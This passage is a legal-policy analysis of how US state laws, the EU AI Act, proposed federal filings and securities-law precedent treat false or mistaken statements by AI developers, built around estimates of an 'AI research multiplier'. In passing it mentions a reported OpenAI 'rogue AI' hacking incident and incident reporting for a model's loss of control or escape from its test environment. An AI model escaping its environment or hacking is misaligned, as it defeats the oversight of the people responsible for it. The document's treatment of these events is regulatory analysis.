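Other parts of the section come closer to one. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of its models, and how it reviews assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. A large developer must comply with its framework as well as publish it, so a promise to assess internal use each quarter becomes binding, and each assessment then requires a summary.

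But the developer decides what to promise. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill set no standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer could commit to very little. For example, a developer whose framework provides for an internal-use assessment "when warranted" might produce no summaries for a year.

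The rules for releasing a model do not close this gap. When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. But deploying means making the model available to a third party, so the developer need not publish summaries for a model that only its own researchers use. Any assessment it does make can also be entirely in words, without a multiplier.

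A large developer must by law cover internal use in its framework, but it has wide freedom over how often to assess the risk and by what method. A developer worried about liability therefore has a reason not to calculate a multiplier at all. It could not safely calculate one for a risk assessment and then deny that the assessment existed, because the denial would be a false statement about how it manages risk.

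If a dispute arose, the state would have some ways to find out what the developer believed. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the disclosure rules and tell the attorney general. An employee who knew that the director privately believed the figure was 3.0 could report that.

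### New York's move away from "knowingly"

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different fault standard. Under the version that legislators passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), a large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents the act required. The research director would not have been liable under this standard for an honest guess, however poor its basis. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

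New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but legislators then rewrote it. According to AI Law Wiki, the replacement became law on March 27, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the act "harmonizes directly" with California's rules. The current text, in the New York State Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), repeats California's ban and exemption almost word for word.

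The New York State Legislature's amendment to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* made the act milder in most ways. It cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But it made the act harsher for careless but honest developers by replacing the word "knowingly" with an exemption that requires reasonableness. It also extended the ban from statements in or about required documents to any statement on the listed subjects. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed returning to a knowing-falsehood standard for a quarterly filing on AI research.

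The amended act also has no equivalent of the 2025 version's requirement that developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Such records would have helped an honest developer show that its estimate was reasonable when made, and helped the state show that an estimate was unreasonable.

The law firm Burgher Gray (2026) criticized the act in January for lacking a safe harbor for incident reports that a developer files in good faith and later corrects. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, which is often too little time to find its cause. Under the amended text, they may file a corrected report, and the general exemption should cover a reasonable first attempt. A developer that revises its multiplier from 2.0 to 3.0 is also correcting an earlier statement, though over a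 longer period, and no provision specifically covers corrected estimates.

New York applies something like strict liability to one kind of statement. Large developers must file their names, addresses, owners and contacts. If the filing contains false information, officials may, after a hearing, charge the developer $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it, and the provision has no good-faith exception. This seems reasonable for recorded facts, because a company can look up who owns it and an honest mistake costs little if fixed promptly.

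New York's regulator also has the power to consider new reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and could conceivably use it to require a multiplier without a new statute. It would then need to decide whether a wrong multiplier counts as a false statement about catastrophic risk, to which the exemption applies, or as a failure to file a "compliant document", which the act punishes separately and without the exemption. A court would probably hesitate to let the state avoid the exemption by relabeling the error, but a careful regulator would settle the question in advance.

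### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and is the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill from before enactment, repeats California's ban, its two-part exemption and its phrase "any assessment". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law bans materially false statements, with a good-faith exception, and sets the same maximum penalties as New York. Illinois also copies New York's daily fine for false ownership information.

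The bill would not require developers to publish a framework until 2028. Before that, its ban on false statements about following a framework would mainly affect developers that already have one, as California requires.

The audits also begin in 2028, as Latham & Watkins notes. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and it may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted materials and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that contains the framework duty, the summary requirement and the false-statement ban. The lead auditor signs a certification of the results.

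This is the closest these state laws come to the certification described at the start, but the auditor vouches for compliance, not for any estimate. An auditor could check that a developer had carried out the assessments it promised and summarized them accurately. If a summary contained a multiplier of 2.0, the auditor might have to consider whether the figure was reasonable, but would not have to certify it as correct. The act's penalty for false statements applies to large developers, not to auditors.

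CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* shows how contested third-party evaluation requirements have been. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York dropped its own after fierce opposition.

### The European Union's negligence rule

Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind chatbots, if it "intentionally or negligently" supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than any of the three states can impose for a single violation.

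The rule covers fewer statements than the American bans because it applies only to answers the Commission receives when it uses its power to request information. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows such requests to check a provider's compliance with the act, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, the power applies from August 2, 2026. The rule would cover a research-speed multiplier in a reply to the Commission, but not a boast about research speed in an interview. It is less clear whether the Commission could make a provider produce an estimate it had never made.

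The article has no separate exemption for honest error, but a careful provider does not need one, because the Commission must find intent or negligence before it can impose a fine. This should protect the same well-founded estimate of 2.0 that California's exemption protects. Two differences from California's law could still hurt a developer. The word "incomplete" might cover an estimate of 2.0 given without its interval, and the article does not require an error to be material, although the Commission must consider the gravity of the infringement when it sets the fine.

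| Law | Statement covered | Fault standard | Protection for honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Any statement on catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also on following their framework | None named; the exemption makes it roughly negligence | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
| New York RAISE Act as passed in 2025, since replaced | Statements and omissions in or about required documents | Knowing falsity | Yes, even if the developer was careless |
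| New York RAISE Act as amended, from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois act, from January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
| New York and Illinois ownership filings | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | None named; close to strict liability | None, but the daily fine stops once the developer corrects the error |
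| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Information supplied at the Commission's request | Intent or negligence | Yes, if the provider was not negligent |

### Do these bans encourage silence?

A commenter in a forum discussion of SB 53 objected that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject, since nobody can sue over an interview question that an executive declines to answer. The commenter thought the effect would be worst for opinions that go against the prevailing view, as happened with COVID-19. Another participant replied that SB 53 also requires developers to disclose fairly detailed information about risk, and that punishing bad-faith falsehoods in those disclosures does more good than harm.

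The exemption answers much of this objection, because an executive who gives an honest view with decent reasons has not broken the law, even if the view turns out to be wrong. The maximum penalty, $1 million, is also less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue, although legal costs and bad publicity could easily matter more.

But the exemption helps least in the case that worried the commenter most. A court deciding whether a statement was reasonable will probably consider what other experts believed at the time. An executive who privately thinks the multiplier is 5, when most of the field thinks it is below 2, may have good reasons that are hard to explain to a judge. That executive loses little by staying silent, so the objection seems right about voluntary remarks, at least for unusual opinions, even if the effect is small.

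Developers have to say something in required disclosures, so vagueness is a more likely danger there than silence. Lawyers already recommend a kind of vagueness for public statements. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, advise AI companies to use "plain, nontechnical language" in public because a court is less likely to measure it against a statutory or industry definition.

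This argument is based on a lawsuit by investors against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. Executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and "Level 4". The court let the investors proceed with their claims over "Level 4", which has a technical definition, but not over "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. By the same logic, saying "AI has greatly accelerated our research" is legally safer than saying "our AI research multiplier was 2.0", and the second statement would become riskier if a statute defined the multiplier.

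Some of the advice from Pao and colleagues doesn't lead to less information. They also tell companies to document the factual basis for each AI-related claim before making it, and to use the same terms with regulators and the public. A company that followed all their advice might publish vaguer statements but keep better records, which would serve regulators with access to those records better than the public.

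So far, SB 53 has not stopped every developer from discussing risk. While its ban was in force, Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026 and detailed measurements of its research in September. This is weak evidence about other developers, because Anthropic supported the bill and may have wanted to discuss risk anyway.

### Complaints and lawsuits so far

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but replied that the group had misread it, and that the safeguards were necessary only when a model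 combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (Fortune, 2026).

Ambiguity was also the issue in the pharmacy case, where the Supreme Court looked at what the company had believed at the time. SB 53's exemption would likewise require OpenAI to have sincerely held its reading when it made the statement, but the reading would also have to be reasonable.

A larger dispute began in August, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Department of Justice announced a subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on November 15. According to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly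 developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that gap a mistake. A false statement about how OpenAI managed such risks could still violate SB 53's ban, and could also fall under California's older laws against deceiving the public.

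Both disputes concern safeguards, and whether a company has them is closer to a recorded fact than to an estimate. Neither involves an honest figure that later proved wrong, so they may be little guide to how a court would judge a multiplier. New York and Illinois cannot enforce their bans before January 2027.

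## A proposed quarterly filing that would punish only knowing falsehood

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to make AI developers report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research. The proposal is part of *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's October 2026 blueprint for federal regulation. Developers would face penalties for lying in a filing or for failing to keep the records behind it. They would not be penalized for an honest but careless estimate, which could break California's law.

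### What a developer would file

The duty would apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI expects this to cover only a handful of companies. They would file once a quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how automated their research is. ARI took this timetable from American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly financial reports and have four business days to report certain important events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor.

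Each filing would center on auditable measures. ARI's main example is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research activity. An inspector could recompute these shares from logs. Another example is the share of AI output that a person examined. If AI agents produced 500,000 pieces of work in a quarter and staff looked at 10,000 of them, that share would be 2%.

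A review rate can be accurate and still mislead, because an engineer who signs off on 2,000 outputs in an eight-hour day spends only about 14 seconds on each. ARI would therefore also make developers report whether human oversight is meaningful. That depends on whether people can and do step in before the output enters other research, whether they have the time and information to check it, and whether the review rules keep them in control. Developers would have to use judgment on all of this, so even the core of the filing would include more than recorded facts.

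Figures that developers estimate themselves would appear only as supplements. ARI's example is "researcher-equivalent hours", presumably the time that human researchers would have needed to do the AI's work. Suppose a company's researchers worked 100,000 hours last quarter, and the AI's work would have taken them another 100,000. The company then got twice as much done as its researchers would have alone, a speed-up of 2.0. If the AI's work would have taken them 200,000 hours, the speed-up was 3.0. The company couldn't tell from its logs which figure was right, because much of what AI agents do, such as running hundreds of minor experiments, is work that no manager would have given to a person. The blueprint does not mention the AI research multiplier, which would belong among the supplements for the same reason.

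The deadline of four business days would leave little time for a careful estimate. Even with extensive access to Anthropic, METR remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. ARI avoids some of this difficulty by basing the extra filing on auditable measures too. A company could see from its logs within days that autonomous agents' share of computing power had jumped from 20% to 35%. ARI doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as material, and leaves the detailed measurement rules to a regulator.

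The filings would be confidential, with public summaries only for the category that covers safety, evaluation and oversight. If a filing needed a closer look, the regulator could examine the developer directly or send an accredited private examiner with access to the developer's internal records.

ARI released the blueprint while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026).

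### Which errors would bring a penalty

ARI's liability rule is only a few sentences long. It would probably apply to the research director's estimate of 2.0 and to the records behind a filing as follows.

| What the developer did | Result under ARI's rule |
|---|---|
| Filed 2.0 after a planned study; a later study gave 3.0 | No penalty |
| Filed 2.0 because two managers guessed it and believed it | No penalty |
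| Filed 2.0 while believing the figure was 3.0 | Penalty |
| Left a data center out of its compute figures by mistake, noticed, and filed a correction | No penalty |
| Failed to keep logs that the law required | Penalty, apparently even if the filing was accurate |
| Truthfully reported a sharp rise in automation | No penalty for the report itself |

The regulator could still respond to a truthful report with an examination or heavier reporting duties. If the report showed that the developer had passed a danger threshold in its own safety framework without taking the steps it had promised, the regulator could penalize the developer for that failure. So developers would have some reason to understate their figures.

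ARI would also protect a developer that finds and corrects its own errors in good faith. This protection is useful even though an honest error would not bring a penalty. Suppose staff discover in March that January's filing left out a data center. A correction gives the regulator proof that the January figure was wrong, and a suspicious official might argue that someone knew it at the time. Without protection, the company's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible. The protection should not help a director who filed 2.0 while believing 3.0 and "corrected" it only after hearing that an employee had gone to the regulator.

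It is less clear whether the protection covers a revised estimate. If a better study raises the estimated multiplier from 2.0 to 3.0, the first filing may have contained a worse estimate rather than an error. A statute could easily remove the doubt by mentioning revisions.

None of this would protect a developer from state law. Under the blueprint, obeying the federal rules would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rules covered the same conduct and were at least as protective. A rule that excuses carelessness is arguably less protective than California's. A developer that guessed 2.0 might therefore escape a federal penalty but still have to defend the guess to California's attorney general.

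### Proving that an estimate was a lie

An inspector can check a recorded fact in the filing against the log. An estimate has no such log, so to show that a developer lied about one, the regulator has to find out what the developer believed.

The best evidence of a knowing falsehood would be an internal figure that contradicts the filed one. If the director filed 2.0 while the company's planners were buying chips on the assumption that the true figure was 3.0, the company would struggle to argue that 2.0 was its honest view. A 3.0 in one employee's spreadsheet would be much weaker evidence, because any company that studies the question properly will have several estimates, as METR did for Anthropic. A regulator would need to show which figure the company relied on.

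It might also have to show that one particular person knew. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled on a case against Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor accused of falsely certifying to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest. The judges refused to let a jury combine what different employees knew to find that the company had a guilty state of mind. If the team that calculated 3.0 never spoke to the director who certified 2.0, a court that followed this decision might find no knowing falsehood.

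A developer can also choose a method because it gives the answer the developer wants. Suppose it tries five methods and files the lowest result. If the methods are independent and each is as uncertain as the director's study, the lowest result will typically be about 1.4 when the true value is 2.0. An expert could defend any of the five methods. "Our best estimate is 1.4" would be a lie if the developer thought 2.0 was closer, but "this method gives 1.4" would be literally true. New York's original RAISE Act also covered misleading statements and omissions, but ARI mentions only knowingly false statements, so the second wording might escape a penalty.

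A regulator could prevent most of this by prescribing the method in advance. If it did not, the dates of internal documents would be useful evidence. A developer that chose its method before seeing any results would be in a much better position than one that switched methods just after getting an unwelcome result.

### Avoiding the facts

A developer that suspects the true figure is bad may prefer not to find out. The leading American decision on deliberate ignorance of this kind is the Supreme Court's in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, had an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did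 not mention that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer found no infringement, and American retailers sold the copies. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent.

The Court held that Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent, but that willful blindness counts as knowledge. A person is willfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. Knowing about a risk and being indifferent to it is not enough. The justices ruled eight to one for SEB, partly because they could see no innocent reason for withholding the information from the lawyer.

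The "high probability" requirement fits estimates poorly. Given the interval of 1.2 to 3.3, the research director thinks there is about a 23% chance that the true multiplier is above 2.5. Canceling a follow-up study to avoid bad news would be a deliberate action, but 23% is hardly a high probability. The case against the director would be much stronger if two pilot studies had already produced estimates near 3.0. A director who never commissions a study has probably taken no deliberate action.

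ARI does not define "knowingly". A court would probably take it to include willful blindness, because the Supreme Court treated that doctrine as well established in criminal law and saw no reason not to apply it in a civil patent case. If Congress copied the broader definition in the False Claims Act, which also covers recklessness, a director who filed a bare 2.0 would be more likely to be liable. The choice of definition could change who is liable more than anything else in ARI's rule.

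### Taking advantage of a vague standard

The terms in a filing may be as uncertain as the numbers. For example, if an AI agent runs experiments for three days after an engineer clicks "approve", the work could be classified as autonomous or supervised. A developer that wanted to report a low figure for autonomous work could call it supervised.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a different framework for frontier AI because it left "severe risk" undefined, although its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depended on the term. Other concepts, including AI that improves itself, had no agreed method of evaluation. The framework called for a government center to develop the methods later, together with the companies the center would be measuring. The institute also pointed out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents,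 the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

The Supreme Court's SuperValu decision makes vagueness less useful to a dishonest developer. The justices gave the example of a road sign that says "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". A driver who sees only the sign may not know what speed is too fast. But the driver may well know if a police officer has said that anything over 50 miles per hour is unreasonable and the other cars are all doing 48. The plaintiffs in SuperValu, a case about pharmacy prices, had similar evidence. They argued that the companies had received notice that "usual and customary" prices meant their discounted prices, had understood it, and had then tried to hide the discounts.

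A regulator can make later lies easier to prove by sending developers written guidance on what counts as autonomous. A developer's own documents could also help prove a lie. If its engineers call a three-day run autonomous when they plan computing needs, and its lawyers call the same run supervised in the filing, a court could infer that the developer did not believe the filing. A developer that sincerely misread an unclear rule would still not be liable, because the proposal would punish only knowing falsehood.

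### Does the rule protect careless reporting?

One objection to punishing only lies is that it seems to favor developers that know little about their own research. The two managers who guessed 2.0 would escape any penalty. Worse, a developer that studies its multiplier carefully, unlike one that guesses, creates documents that could later contradict its filing.

ARI would presumably answer that the estimates matter less than the rest of the filing. The most important figures would come from logs that the developer would have to keep and an examiner could check. The penalty for missing records also does not seem to depend on intent. This is a good answer for the share of computing power, though auditing that share is harder than it sounds. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing work, including details such as the type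 of work and the chip-hours used. They consider the basic version of their method too weak to verify a slowdown in AI research, because companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat. With additional measures, they think the error could be limited to about 6%.

Dean and Larsen want to separate research that makes models more capable from everything else. Separating autonomous work from supervised work might be harder, but even an error several times larger would be small compared with the uncertainty in the director's multiplier. The top of that multiplier's interval is almost three times the bottom.

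The answer is weaker for the multiplier. Officials who want to know how fast AI is speeding up research will look at the supplements, because the share of computing power used by autonomous agents could double while the pace of research barely changed. Developers could then guess the figure that interests these officials most without penalty.

Congress could fix much of this by requiring developers to record the method, data and uncertainty behind every estimate they file. A manager who guessed would have to admit that in the record or break the record-keeping rule. The law still wouldn't punish an honest guess, but the regulator would know how little to rely on it. ARI's blueprint would allow this requirement, since it doesn't specify which records developers must keep.

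### Two bills in Congress

Members of the House of Representatives introduced two narrower bills in the summer of 2026. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the first, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on June 25. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would decide which models to cover and would consult developers and other experts on the reporting thresholds.

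Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with four cosponsors from both parties. They took it from a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model. Larger developers would also have to publish safety frameworks and undergo annual independent audits.

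Both bills mainly concern events, such as a break-in or a model escaping its test environment. Such events are usually closer to recorded fact than a multiplier is, although people may disagree about whether a brief escape amounts to "loss of control". A multiplier could still come up under the FRONTIER Act if a developer used one in its safety framework.

Under either bill, someone who lied to the Commerce Department would risk prosecution under an existing criminal statute, which covers anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement to the federal government. The maximum sentence is generally five years in prison. An honest mistake is not a crime under the statute, even if it was careless. ARI's standard of knowing falsity is therefore close to the rule that already applies to statements to federal agencies. ARI would mainly add the duty to keep records, the examinations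 and the protection for corrections. If Congress also made the new penalties civil, the regulator would normally have to show only that the filer more likely than not lied, instead of proving it beyond reasonable doubt.

Finding evidence of a lie could be difficult under the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill requires an incident report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. It leaves any other requirements to later regulations. It does not give the department power to subpoena the documents behind a report, and it omits the whistleblower protections that were in the discussion draft. Criminal prosecutors can obtain documents through a grand jury, but they would first need some reason to suspect a lie.

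The bill would also override state laws on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Its sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois acts among those affected. If the override removed the states' bans on false statements, California might no longer be able to punish careless estimates. ARI's narrower approach would leave stricter state rules in place.

In September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders, urging that any federal law leave states free to go further than Congress. The Senate was still working on its own framework.

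### The case for voluntary publication

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would require developers by law to explain their precautions against the risks of automated research, but would let them decide whether to publish these figures, such as a multiplier. In August 2026, IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommended that developers and industry bodies publicly share information about trends and risks in research automation. It recommended legislation for other subjects, including risk management, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

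The state of the evidence gives this position some support. IFP found good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but only limited and conflicting evidence that this is speeding up AI progress overall. A law that required one measure now might make a poor one hard to replace. Voluntary publication also does well on two of IFP's criteria for early policies: they should do little harm if the risks turn out to be small, and they should not create a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse.

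It does less well on another of IFP's criteria, that policy should not disadvantage more cautious companies. A company that publishes a worrying multiplier attracts criticism and may face liability in California. A rival with the same multiplier can avoid both by publishing nothing. Readers would then see figures mostly from companies that were unusually open or had reassuring results.

Anthropic's conduct can support either side. No law required it to publish its September measurements, and it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment, which was also voluntary, to avoid helping competitors.

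That is a sensible reason for keeping information from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a government office that can protect secrets. A confidential filing could therefore contain evidence that no company would publish, which seems to be the best argument for ARI's approach. Researchers and officials need more evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that existing data could not settle how automated research would develop, and that better access to indicators would be valuable.

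IFP thinks that evaluating claims about automated research takes more than open letters and companies' private studies. It proposes giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, partly to improve the government's understanding. But extra staff could not make a developer keep records, so if officials suspected that a voluntarily published multiplier was a lie, they might find no earlier estimate to compare it with.

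## The 1995 US safe harbor for forward-looking statements

ARI's standard of knowing falsity has a precedent in American securities law. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act (PSLRA) of 1995 contains a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, meaning projections, plans and predictions. Under the safe harbor, investors who sue a listed company over a wrong forecast generally have to prove that someone in charge knew it was false. In some courts, a company that attached good enough warnings wins even if its executives knew that the forecast was false.

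### Why Congress protected forecasts

In November 2001 Baxter International, which makes medical products, forecast that its revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens" in 2002, and it repeated the forecast for months. In July 2002 it announced disappointing results and its shares fell from $43 to $32. Investors sued, claiming that Baxter had known the forecast was too optimistic. In *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated*, Judge Easterbrook (2004) remarked that the investors were accusing Baxter of stupidity as much as dishonesty, since the truth was bound to come out quickly.

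Any company that publishes forecasts will sometimes miss one, and a sharp fall in its share price gives investors a reason to sue. Even an honest company may then settle, because it is expensive to hand over internal documents and have lawyers question executives. According to Wiggin's *Forward-Looking Statements are Given Safe-Harbor By Congress (Securities Litigation Reform)* (1996), many in Congress considered a large number of securities lawsuits frivolous, and many companies had avoided making forecasts. Judge Cox, in *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (1999), quoted a congressional report that called this a "muzzling effect".

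The SEC had already tried to encourage forecasts in 1979 with Rule 175. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a forecast is not fraudulent unless someone shows that the company made it "without a reasonable basis" or "other than in good faith". The exemption in California's SB 53 uses almost the same test, but Rule 175 clearly puts the burden of proof on the accuser.

One early case under the rule concerned Commonwealth Edison, an electric utility that kept underestimating what its nuclear reactors would cost. The court ruled for the utility in 1989. Easterbrook later explained that the company's projections assumed nothing unexpected would happen, and that investors could discount the figures because some things always go wrong.

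Companies had two complaints about Rule 175. It applied mainly to documents filed with the SEC, so it did not protect an executive who answered an analyst's question by telephone. And a court often cannot decide whether a forecast had a reasonable basis until it has seen the evidence, and by then the company has paid much of the cost of the lawsuit. Easterbrook describes the 1995 safe harbor as a compromise between legislators who wanted no safe harbor and others who wanted to extend Rule 175 to press releases and spoken statements.

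Rule 175 remains in force, and it also covers the value of a company's proved oil and gas reserves, which is only partly a forecast. This value depends on future sales and on how much oil is in the ground today, which geologists have to infer. Securities law therefore already has a safe harbor for an estimate that, like the AI research multiplier, rests partly on a present quantity that no one has recorded.

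### What counts as forward-looking

The PSLRA's safe harbor (15 U.S.C. § 78u-5) covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, people who speak on their behalf, outside reviewers they have hired, and underwriters who use their information. It usually does not protect an AI developer that has never sold shares to the public.

The statement must also belong to one of six categories:

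- a projection of revenue, earnings, capital spending or another financial item
- management's plans and objectives for future operations
- a statement of future economic performance
- the assumptions behind any of these
- an outside reviewer's report, to the extent that it assesses the company's forecast
- a "projection or estimate" of anything else that the SEC specifies by rule

The last category lets the SEC protect estimates of research speed without new legislation. Because it includes estimates as well as projections, it might even cover an estimate of last quarter's speed.

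Courts look beyond a statement's grammar when deciding whether it is a forecast. In August 1996 Ivax, a maker of generic drugs, reported a quarterly loss but announced that "the challenges unique to this period in our history are now behind us." On September 30 it said it expected to lose $43 million in the third quarter. In November it reported a loss of $179 million, of which $104 million came from writing down goodwill, the amount paid for acquired businesses above the value of their identifiable assets. The share price plummeted, and investors sued.

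The investors argued that a sentence in the present tense cannot be a prediction. Cox disagreed, because only later events could show whether the worst was over. Cox also treated Ivax's claim that it was "very well positioned" in its market as a prediction. This reading is generous to companies, since much of what executives say about a company's present condition implies something about its future.

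### Three routes to protection

A forecast qualifies for the safe harbor if it meets any one of three conditions, which Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA* calls "separate and alternative inlets."

The first is a warning. The company must identify the statement as forward-looking and accompany it with "meaningful cautionary statements" that name important factors that could make actual results differ materially from the statement. An executive speaking aloud may instead point listeners to a document containing the warnings.

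Second, the safe harbor protects immaterial forecasts. This adds little, because investors who sue for fraud must prove materiality anyway. Courts also dismiss claims over vague optimism, which they call "puffery". The chief financial officer of Funko, which sells vinyl figurines, said that its inventory was "in a really good healthy position". Millions of the figurines turned out to be unsellable. In *Constr. Laborers Pension Trust v. Funko Inc*, a federal appeals court held that investors know to discount such remarks (Mendoza 2026). An AI developer would probably also avoid liability for saying that AI had given its research "a really healthy boost", but investors would learn almost nothing from the statement.

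Under the third route, the company wins if the investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. If the forecast came from the company itself, they must prove that an executive officer made or approved it with that knowledge. Suppose a developer's planning team calculates that AI will not speed up research next year, and the chief executive, who has not seen the calculation, announces that AI will double the pace of research. The planners' knowledge would not deprive the company of this protection.

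Recklessness does not defeat the safe harbor either. In most securities fraud cases, investors can win by proving what Mendoza calls "deliberate recklessness to an obvious danger of misleading investors". Ivax's investors wanted a similar standard for forecasts, but the safe harbor requires them to prove "actual knowledge". Congress evidently had the difference in mind, because the preceding section of the act, on how defendants share the damages, specifies that reckless conduct is not a knowing violation.

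In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), investors sued over a forecast of bond losses. American Express had written down its portfolio of high-yield bonds by $182 million and then told investors it expected much lower losses from then on, according to Quimbee's *Slayton v. American Express Co*. In July 2001 it announced a further charge of $826 million. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found the company's warnings too vague to qualify for the safe harbor. But the company still won, as the opinion on FindLaw explains, because the investors had not alleged facts showing that it actually knew its forecast was false. Executives had learned that more bonds were defaulting, but apparently not how large the losses would be. Reassuring investors at that point may have been reckless, but recklessness was not enough to make the company liable for a forecast.

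The PSLRA also requires investors to set out specific facts that strongly suggest the defendant had the required state of mind, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. The law firm Pillsbury described their burden after *Slayton* as heavy. Without a whistleblower, or a public filing that contradicts the forecast, they may be unable to show what an executive knew. A regulator that could examine records would not have this difficulty, so an actual-knowledge standard would protect a lying developer less from a regulator than it protects companies from shareholders.

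### When a warning is meaningful

Easterbrook complained that the requirement of "meaningful cautionary statements" is "not itself meaningful". A company needs the safe harbor only when its disclosures are false or incomplete, and investors can then argue that its warnings must have been inadequate.

Courts agree that boilerplate, meaning a standard warning that would suit any company, does not count. They also agree that a company need not have predicted what actually went wrong. Ivax had not warned of a goodwill writedown, but Cox considered its warnings detailed and informative, and held that warning investors of risks of similar significance was enough.

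Baxter's warnings mentioned interest rates, competition, manufacturing capacity and particular product lines, so they weren't pure boilerplate. But the investors complained that Baxter had not disclosed more specific problems. Its kidney-care division had missed internal budgets for years, and a sterility failure had forced it to destroy products at a cost of more than $10 million. Baxter replied that it had named the parts of its business where problems might arise. Easterbrook rejected this argument because it would let any company list all its lines of business, warn of possible problems in each, and escape liability "even if a precipice was in sight".

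The outcome depended on whether Baxter had named the principal risks it faced when it made the forecast. The court could not tell without seeing internal documents, so it let the case continue. Baxter's warnings had also stayed the same while its situation changed. Commentators feared that companies would publish fewer forecasts in response. About two years later, Paul, Weiss, a law firm that often defends companies in such cases, reported that the feared demise of the safe harbor had not happened.

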